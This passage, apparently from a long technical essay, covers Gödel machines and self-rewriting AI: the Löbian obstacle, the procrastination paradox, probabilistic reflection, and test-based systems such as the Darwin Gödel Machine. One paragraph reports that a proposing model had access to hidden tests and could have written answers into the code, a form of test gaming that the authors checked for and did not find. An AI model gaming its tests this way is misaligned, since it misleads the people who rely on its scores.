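A Gödel machine is a machine of this kind whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it faces the same obstacle when it considers installing another Gödel machine with the same theory, T. They also argue that it can never prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot rule out that T is inconsistent, and if T were inconsistent, continuing might lead to a proof in favour of any program, including the best possible one.

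That inference is too broad. In the lever example from the previous section, the machine can prove that switching is strictly better without assuming that T is consistent, because no later program could make up for a lost lever press. The difficulty remains for rewrites whose value depends on what the search would find if the machine kept searching instead of switching. A faster proof searcher is the main example.

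### The procrastination paradox

A machine that was simply allowed to trust its own proofs could go wrong, so the obstacle is more than a quirk of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which a machine's goal is that a button gets pressed at some time, no matter when. In each cycle the machine can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation in the next cycle.

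If the machine may assume that its future proofs are true, it can reason as follows. In the next cycle, it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. The button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting now does no harm. The machine therefore waits, and because every later cycle is identical, it keeps waiting and never presses the button.

A machine that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot make this argument, so it presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC avoids the paradox. Any method of overcoming the obstacle has to let the machine approve good successors without letting it put off its task forever.

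### Rewrites that need less trust

Schmidhuber expects a Gödel machine to keep its proof searcher in many cases and only speed up parts of it, or change the order in which it generates proofs. He also suggests that the machine might replace or supplement its axioms with theorems derived from them, so that it need not prove those theorems again. The kinds of rewrite differ in what they require the machine to prove about later proofs:

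| Rewrite | What the machine must prove about later proofs |
|---|---|
| A new problem solver, with no searcher afterwards | Nothing, since there will be none |
| A new problem solver, with the old searcher left running | That later rewrites will come at the same times and be worth no less than before |
| The whole machine gives the same outputs, only sooner | Nothing, if earlier outputs never reduce utility |
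| The same system with a faster or reordered search | That earlier or different rewrites will be better |
| Derived theorems added as axioms | The same, because the search finds its proofs sooner |
| New axioms that the old ones do not imply | That the stronger system's target theorems are true |

Suppose a machine has a fixed input and is rewarded only for speed, and a rewrite makes all its outputs come sooner. Any false theorem that would have misled the old machine would mislead the new one in the same way, so T's soundness does not affect the comparison between the two machines.

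If the machine also acts in the world, a faster search changes when rewrites take effect relative to its other work. In the earlier example of a faster subroutine, the machine had to prove that making later rewrites sooner would help. It may be able to prove this for a particular group of rewrites, for example if it can prove that they only ever replace a subroutine with a faster equivalent. But it cannot prove this for every rewrite that T might justify.

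New axioms need the most trust. If T proved that T plus a new axiom is sound, it would also prove its own consistency, which T cannot do if it is consistent. Human mathematicians who accept T may have good reasons to accept the axiom too, but the machine could not turn those reasons into a proof in T that the extended system is sound.

Limiting the length of proofs gives another way round Löb's theorem. For any particular statement φ and any limit N, T proves that if φ has a proof of at most N bits, then φ is true. This can be shown by checking every string of up to N bits. If one of them proves φ, then T proves φ, and if none does, T proves that no such proof exists. A machine with a limited lifetime only has to rely on proofs of limited length, so in principle this is enough. But there are about 2^N strings to check, so the machine would have to finish the slow search before it could approve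 the faster one.

Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that proofs of a weaker claim, that no contradiction has a proof of at most N symbols, can grow in length as a power of N instead of exponentially. This could help a machine whose axioms determine everything that will happen until a fixed end, because consistency then ensures that its target theorems are true. But N would have to be large enough to cover a calculation of the machine's whole remaining life, and writing down the proof might take longer than that life.

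### Whether the meta-levels collapse into one

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine can improve itself without a second program to check the improvements, a third to check changes to the second, and so on. A target theorem compares total future utility, which includes the effects of every later rewrite. Any proof of a target theorem therefore shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. Schmidhuber writes that all "meta-levels" of the system "are collapsed into one". He gives the same answer to the worry that a harmless first rewrite might lead to a destructive one.

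Schmidhuber is right that if the target theorem is true, the machine does better by switching, even after counting the damage that later rewrites may do. But collapsing all the meta-levels into one means that a single proof has to justify the switch. If the successor will keep rewriting itself, that proof has to cover decisions the successor will base on proofs nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem rules out the simplest way of covering them.

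Schmidhuber's paper does not mention Löb's theorem. The Löbian obstacle does not refute his Global Optimality Theorem, which applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved worthwhile. But he presents the machine's ability to change its proof searcher as its main advantage over AIXItl and Hutter search, and because of the obstacle, the machine may often fail to prove such changes worthwhile.

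### Successors with weaker systems

The simplest remedy is to have each machine use a weaker formal system than its predecessor did. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of such systems from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ plus axioms asserting that T₀ is sound, T₂ is T₁ plus axioms asserting that T₁ is sound, and so on. A machine using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, because T₇ includes the assumption needed in step 3, that T₆ is sound. After seven such rewrites, the machine is using T₀ and cannot repeat the argument.

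Running out of rewrites is not a serious problem in practice, though Fallenstein and Soares find the limit unsatisfying. The designer could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which takes hardly longer to describe than T₇. Set theorists commonly assume that ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number. If it is, every theory in the sequence is consistent. Moving from one theory to the next weaker one loses little that an ordinary speed-up would need.

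The ladder solves only part of the problem for a Gödel machine. It lets a machine with T₇ rely on rewrites that a T₆ successor will approve. But the target theorem also depends on what would happen if the machine kept using T₇, and the machine still cannot prove how good the rewrites it approves with T₇ would be. The simplified machine avoids this problem because its fallback is a fixed action.

A 2013 result of Fallenstein's removes the countdown. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is correct about a limited class of statements. Statements in this class claim that a property holds for every number n, where a computer can check each case, such as "up to time n, the machine does not destroy the world". A machine that moves one place along the sequence at each rewrite never reaches the end. The goal in the procrastination paradox is outside this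 class, because no finite period of waiting can refute the claim that the button will eventually be pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of rewards into this form. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. After ten steps, the remaining weights add up to only 1/1,024. A computer can therefore calculate an upper estimate for the new action's total by assuming all remaining rewards are 1, and a lower estimate for the fallback's total by assuming they are 0. The new action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when none of its upper estimates, after any number of steps, is below any of the fallback's lower estimates.

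This method requires computable expected rewards, so it doesn't work with AIXI's universal prior. It also works only for "at least as good", not for "strictly better", because a strict inequality is a different kind of statement, namely that a gap between the two totals appears at some point. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which uses ≥, therefore suits the method better than his original one.

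Parametric polymorphism, another proposal in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, lets every machine use the same system. The system T_κ contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number, and it has axioms of this form:

```
if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)
```

The axioms are vacuously true when κ = 0, and for each larger number their truth depends only on the case below it, so the system's theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. Löb's theorem does not apply because φ(κ − 1) is a different statement from φ(κ).

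Suppose each machine must prove that its action will cause no disaster for κ steps. If its successor will have such a proof, the machine can infer that there will be no disaster for κ − 1 steps after the successor acts. Adding the present step gives κ steps, so the machine can approve the successor. However, the machine cannot prove that κ exceeds any particular number. It could not justify taking ten steps to build a faster searcher that helps only once it is built, because for all the machine can prove, κ might be 5.

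### Replacing proof with probability

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent can assign a 99% probability to T's target theorems being true and install a faster searcher because doing so has higher expected utility. It never needs to prove □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem does not block the rewrite. If all the successors use the same T, the 1% of doubt does not grow with each rewrite, because they all depend on the same fact, whether T is sound. But avoiding the obstacle does not by itself show that such an agent will keep its design, and Armstrong did not prove that it would.

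Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a system that assigns probabilities to all statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle is:

```
if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P(φ) < b ) = 1
```

The system can determine each of its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, but not exactly. The sentence G, defined as "P(G) is less than 1", illustrates this. If P(G) were less than 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be 1, which makes G false even though the system is certain of it. But for any given number below 1, such as 0.999, the system is also certain that P(G) is greater than that number, so its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive amount.

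Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute it. Fallenstein and Soares report that the assignment also leads to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form. They take this as evidence that the problem comes from trusting one's successors too much, whether that trust rests on proofs or on probabilities.

Reflective oracles also use randomness to avoid contradiction. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider a program that queries the oracle about the program's own output and then outputs the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Such an oracle lets a version of AIXI reason about environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. Fallenstein and colleagues note that no such oracles exist in the real world, and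 that real systems will instead have to predict each other while uncertain about mathematical facts.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable way to handle that uncertainty. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices are set so that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. As a result, the price of any provable statement approaches 1. The method also comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. Given only that its later probability for φ will be above 90%, its present probability for φ would be at least about 90%.

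A Gödel machine would need this kind of trust to value a better searcher, but the known algorithm for logical induction is extremely slow. Each day it considers more traders and searches for acceptable prices by brute force. With 100 statements and prices in whole hundredths, there are 101^100, or about 10^200, combinations of prices. The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. A machine that adopted it to get past the Löbian obstacle would therefore have an overhead much like the one it was meant to remove.

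Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Tiling results concern whether an agent would preserve its way of making decisions, not how quickly it can find a better proof searcher.

A designer can also let the machine change part of itself without proof. In Fallenstein and Soares's simplified machine, the designer could permanently fix the verifier and its axioms and let the machine change the suggester without proving a target theorem. Löb's theorem is then no obstacle, because the designer's own belief that T is sound justifies trusting every rewrite the verifier will ever accept. However, Schmidhuber's guarantee no longer applies to changes to the suggester, so the machine has to test whether a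 new one is faster.

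## Systems that test their changes instead of proving them

The self-rewriting programs in this section accept changes based on test results or statistics. The main attempt to build a machine that requires a proof before it rewrites itself produced the tools for self-inspection but not the complete machine.

### Attempts to build the original

In 2011, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published a Gödel machine specification that programmers could implement. They had found three gaps in the original. Its utility function adds up future rewards without specifying how to determine what the machine will be doing when it receives them. Its target theorem mentions the switchbit but not switchprog, the program that carries out the rewrite. The original also leaves unclear how the machine's storage represents the environment, the probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

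Steunebrink and Schmidhuber filled these gaps with continuations. A continuation describes everything a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C if B is true and D if it is not". The utility of running continuation c from state s is then

```
u(s, c) = expected value of [ reward in s + u(s′, c′) ]
```

where s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. Most instructions bring no reward, so most of the terms are zero. The sum ends when there is nothing left to run, so the formula does not need a lifetime T.

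The new target theorem compares two continuations from the same future state:

```
u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})
```

Running the scheduler, which divides time between the solver and the searcher, means continuing as before. As in the original theorem, both sides use the present machine's reward function, but take their model of the environment from the future state, because the machine may have learned more by then.

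The machine can look for a rewrite in two ways. It can derive theorems until one has the right form, as in Schmidhuber's initial search. Or, in a method close to testing, it can start with a candidate rewrite, perhaps one suggested by the methods compilers use to speed up programs, and simulate running with and without it on a copy of its state until it can determine which is better. But simulating the rest of the machine's run on the same hardware would take at least as long as the run itself, so the machine would usually need a shorter argument that the rewrite is better.

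Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also claimed that adding a proof searcher to an existing solver is always harmless. If the searcher takes half the time, a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. But without the searcher, the solver could use all of the faster computer's time.

By then they had built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and a language in which code can inspect and change itself. A second paper, from 2012, discussed the technical problems of building such systems. When Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink in October 2013, the system was called Sleight. It translates programs from the language Scheme and gives them access to all their variables and pending function calls while they run. A process can cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine.

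Steunebrink described the full Gödel machine as ongoing work. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside Sleight could reason about them. He saw Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about a running program that includes the prover. He was also working on AERA, an architecture designed to grow from a small initial program, and thought people might have to test and correct such systems as they grew. Nobody appears to have published a complete Gödel machine by October 2026.

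### Proofs, statistical guarantees and test scores

A self-modifying program can require different kinds of evidence before it accepts a change:

| Evidence | What it supports | Main ways it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Switching has higher expected utility than continuing | False axioms or an unsound formal system |
| Statistical guarantee | The chance of accepting a useless change is below a chosen limit | Future tasks that differ from the test tasks |
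| Better test score | The new version did better on the tasks it tried | Different future tasks, or luck |

The cost of a statistical guarantee depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same n tasks, drawn at random from those the program will face. Each version scores 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, so the difference on each task is −1, 0 or 1. If the new version is no better on average, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that it still scores higher by ε or more:

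```
chance ≤ exp( −n · ε² / 2 )
```

To keep this chance below δ, the program needs about 2 · ln(1/δ) / ε² tasks:

| Observed gain | Tasks for one change, δ = 5% | Tasks per change if 80 changes share the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 150 | 370 |
| 10 points | 600 | 1,480 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 148,000 |

The last column is for a program that tests many changes. If it tried 80 useless changes and had a 5% chance of accepting each, it would accept four on average. Lowering the chance for each change to 5%/80 keeps the chance of accepting any useless change below 5%. This requires about two and a half times as many tasks, whereas detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many.

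Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it assumes very little about the scores. Suppose the new version succeeds where the old one failed on 10% of all tasks, and fails where the old one succeeded on 5%. An ordinary one-sided significance test would accept this five-point gain after about 160 tasks instead of 2,400, but that test relies on an approximation.

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, uses the agent's own reward as the test score. The agent keeps a record of its changes so that it can undo them. At certain times, it calculates its average reward per cycle since the start of its life and since each change still in force. These averages must rise from the oldest change to the newest:

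```
R(t)/t  <  (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁)  <  (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂)  <  …
```

R(t) is the total reward up to the present cycle t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the changes. If the averages are out of order, the agent undoes its most recent change and checks again.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per cycle until it makes change A at cycle 400, then 2 per cycle until it makes change B at cycle 800, then 1.5 per cycle. At cycle 1,000, its average reward per cycle is 1.5 since the start, 1.83 since A and 1.5 since B. The agent undoes B and keeps A.

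The average reward since a change includes the effects of everything that followed, so a change to how the agent learns can get credit for the later changes it leads to. The algorithm also needs no separate tests, but it does not run the old version alongside the new one. If the environment had started giving higher rewards at cycle 800, the agent might have kept a useless change made at that moment.

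### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with programming tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests might seem certain to help a coding agent, but it could confuse the agent if its language model is suited to a different set-up. A better theorem prover would not help, because nobody has axioms from which to deduce how a language model will respond to a new tool.

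The agents are Python programs that use a language model with fixed weights. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent who programs better will also be better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a programming task.

The system keeps an archive of agents and adds to it as follows:

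1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. The language model o1 reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code.
5. Agents that pass attempt up to 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two attempts another 140.
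6. The new agent joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to its weight:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 · (score − 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + number of working children)
```

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few working children. With three agents in the archive, the chances might be:

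| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 37.5% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 44.7% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17.8% |

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in real Python projects. Polyglot asks it to write solutions in six programming languages, usually in a single file. Each run produced 80 new agents:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
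|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The best Polyglot agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Part of the larger gain was probably luck, since an agent that happens to do well on a small set of tasks is more likely to be selected.

The agents learned to view selected lines of a file, replace short pieces of text, and make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best one. The best agent on SWE-bench did about as well as the best verified open-source agent designed by people, but not as well as the best closed-source agents. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a system that only accepted higher scores would have rejected both.

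### What the changes contributed

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, parent is the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the edits, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 in the full system. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require agents to become better at editing. The rest is some evidence for self-improvement. So is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system but 32.5% when the first agent made all the edits.

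Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench comparison appears to use only one run of each version, so chance could explain some of the 11-point difference.

The improvements also worked in some new settings. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with the first agent's 20.0%. Changing the language model had mixed results:

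| Agent and replacement model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point are too small to add much support.

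When proposing improvements, o1 received the hidden tests for the failed tasks, so it could have suggested writing the answers into the code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no sign of this. The improvements also transferred between benchmarks, which suggests that they were more than a set of stored answers.

### What the system could not change

The agents could change their tools, instructions and working methods, but not the weights of their language models. They also could not change the archive, the choice of parents or the tests that decided which agents to keep. Zhang and colleagues leave training new models and changing the exploration process for future work.

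In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that writes the edits can improve, but the procedure that chooses among the results stays the same. This is a major difference from Schmidhuber's design, in which the machine can rewrite the whole search for improvements. The fixed procedure also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because every agent is scored on the same outside tests and none has to prove that it can trust its successor.

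One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went on testing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or $5.83 each. If 41 of the 80 new agents attempted 60 tasks and the other 39 attempted only 10, the tests would have cost about $16,600, or three quarters of the total. This doesn't include the extra 140 tasks for the strongest agents. On Polyglot, 60 tasks cost only about $5 with the cheaper model o3-mini.

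### Other replacements for the proof

The Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a single program that solves tasks and rewrites itself. It uses a language model to choose changes based on feedback from the tasks. Each change requires a call to the model, and measuring its effect also requires a run through the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that solving the tasks may require different skills from self-modification. If so, a higher score gives little reason to expect better changes in future. The Gödel Agent also lacks the Darwin Gödel Machine's method of exploring from an archive, so it is more likely to get stuck.

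The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues in 2025, judges an agent by its descendants as well as its own score. Its measure, clade metaproductivity, is meant to capture how promising a whole lineage is. The system estimates it by pooling test results:

```
estimate = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted
```

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 15 of 60 each. Agent B solves 24 of 60, but its children solve 33 and 36. The estimate pools each agent's results with its children's, which gives 60/180 (33%) for A and 93/180 (52%) for B, so B is the more promising parent even though A has the higher score.

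This estimate is closer to the target theorem than an agent's own score is, because the estimate and the theorem both take later rewrites into account. However, the theorem concerns future rewrites, while the estimate averages past results and may be wrong about the next child. For an agent without descendants, the estimate is the agent's own score. The system can also test an agent on one task at a time and give more tests to promising agents, so it needs fewer tests to reject a weak change than it would with a fixed set of 60 tasks.

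*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the assumption that better programmers are better at improving themselves. It combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes changes into one fully editable program. The system can therefore improve how it makes changes even when its tasks have nothing to do with programming. It still relies on test scores instead of proofs, so the time needed to evaluate a change depends on the tasks. Checking a program's output may take a second, while an experiment with a physical robot could take hours.

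The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Xuening Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts a change only if a statistical test supports it at a chosen level of confidence. It divides a total error budget among its tests to limit the chance of ever accepting a useless change. Wu and colleagues applied it to machine-learning methods rather than to agents that rewrite all their own code.

Such a guarantee would be expensive for the Darwin Gödel Machine. By Hoeffding's inequality, confirming a five-point gain from a single change requires 2,400 tasks, which would cost about $14,000 at SWE-bench prices or $200 at Polyglot prices. If 80 changes share the error budget, an agent tested on 200 tasks must beat the version it is compared with by about 27 points. The 30-point gain from the first agent to the best one is large enough, but most individual steps between them would be too small. Even the total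 gain is not truly guaranteed, because the system used some of the same tasks to develop the agents, and a fair test would need new ones.

### What becomes of the overhead

A blind search for a change of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, would have 2^8,000 candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced only 80 new agents on SWE-bench, and about 41 of them could still edit code. It could find working changes in so few attempts because its language models had already learned from large amounts of human-written code. The computation for that training was done once and also serves the models' other users.

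The exponential factor can still return. If a model generates a useful change with probability P on each attempt, the system needs 1/P attempts on average, as in Levin search. P may be large for a familiar improvement, such as a tool for editing single lines, but it could be 2^(−100) or less for a method unlike anything in the training data. The archive lets the system return to any working agent, but this does not help if the model almost never generates the change the system needs.

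For the changes that models do propose, evaluation becomes the main expense. Ignoring the chance of wrongly rejecting a useful change, the average cost of finding one is

```
(cost of a proposal + number of test tasks × cost per task) / P
```

If one proposal in ten is useful, and each costs $10 to write and $350 to test, finding a useful change costs $3,600 on average. This is affordable, but the cost rises as the remaining improvements get smaller, because reliably detecting a one-point gain takes 100 times as many tasks as detecting a ten-point gain. By contrast, proving that a subroutine takes 1% fewer steps need not be harder than proving that it takes half as many.

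These systems also lose the guarantee of global optimality. Unlike a target theorem, a benchmark score covers only a sample of tasks and may leave out the cost of running the agent. Zhang and colleagues report that their better agents cost more to run than the first one, although cost and performance did not always rise together. Their archive makes mistakes less serious because the system can go back to an earlier agent.

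### Whether the improvement pays for itself

A self-improvement run pays for itself if the improved agent saves enough on later work. Suppose the first and best SWE-bench agents both cost $5.83 per attempt. The first solves 20% of its tasks, so each solution costs $29.17 on average, while the best solves 50%, at $11.67 each. At a saving of $17.50 per solved task, the $22,000 run would pay for itself after about 1,260 solved tasks. If the best agent cost two and a half times as much per attempt, it would save nothing, though it would still solve tasks that the first agent could not.

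Improvement compounds only if better agents make further improvements larger or cheaper to find. The full system produced a higher share of working agents, which suggests that they do, but it also cost more per point gained. The version in which the first agent made all the edits cost about $10,000 for a gain of 19 points, or $530 per point, while the full system cost about $730 per point. Zhang and colleagues argue that the higher cost is worthwhile because the cheaper version soon stopped making much progress. They leave open whether the full system would keep improving beyond 80 new agents.
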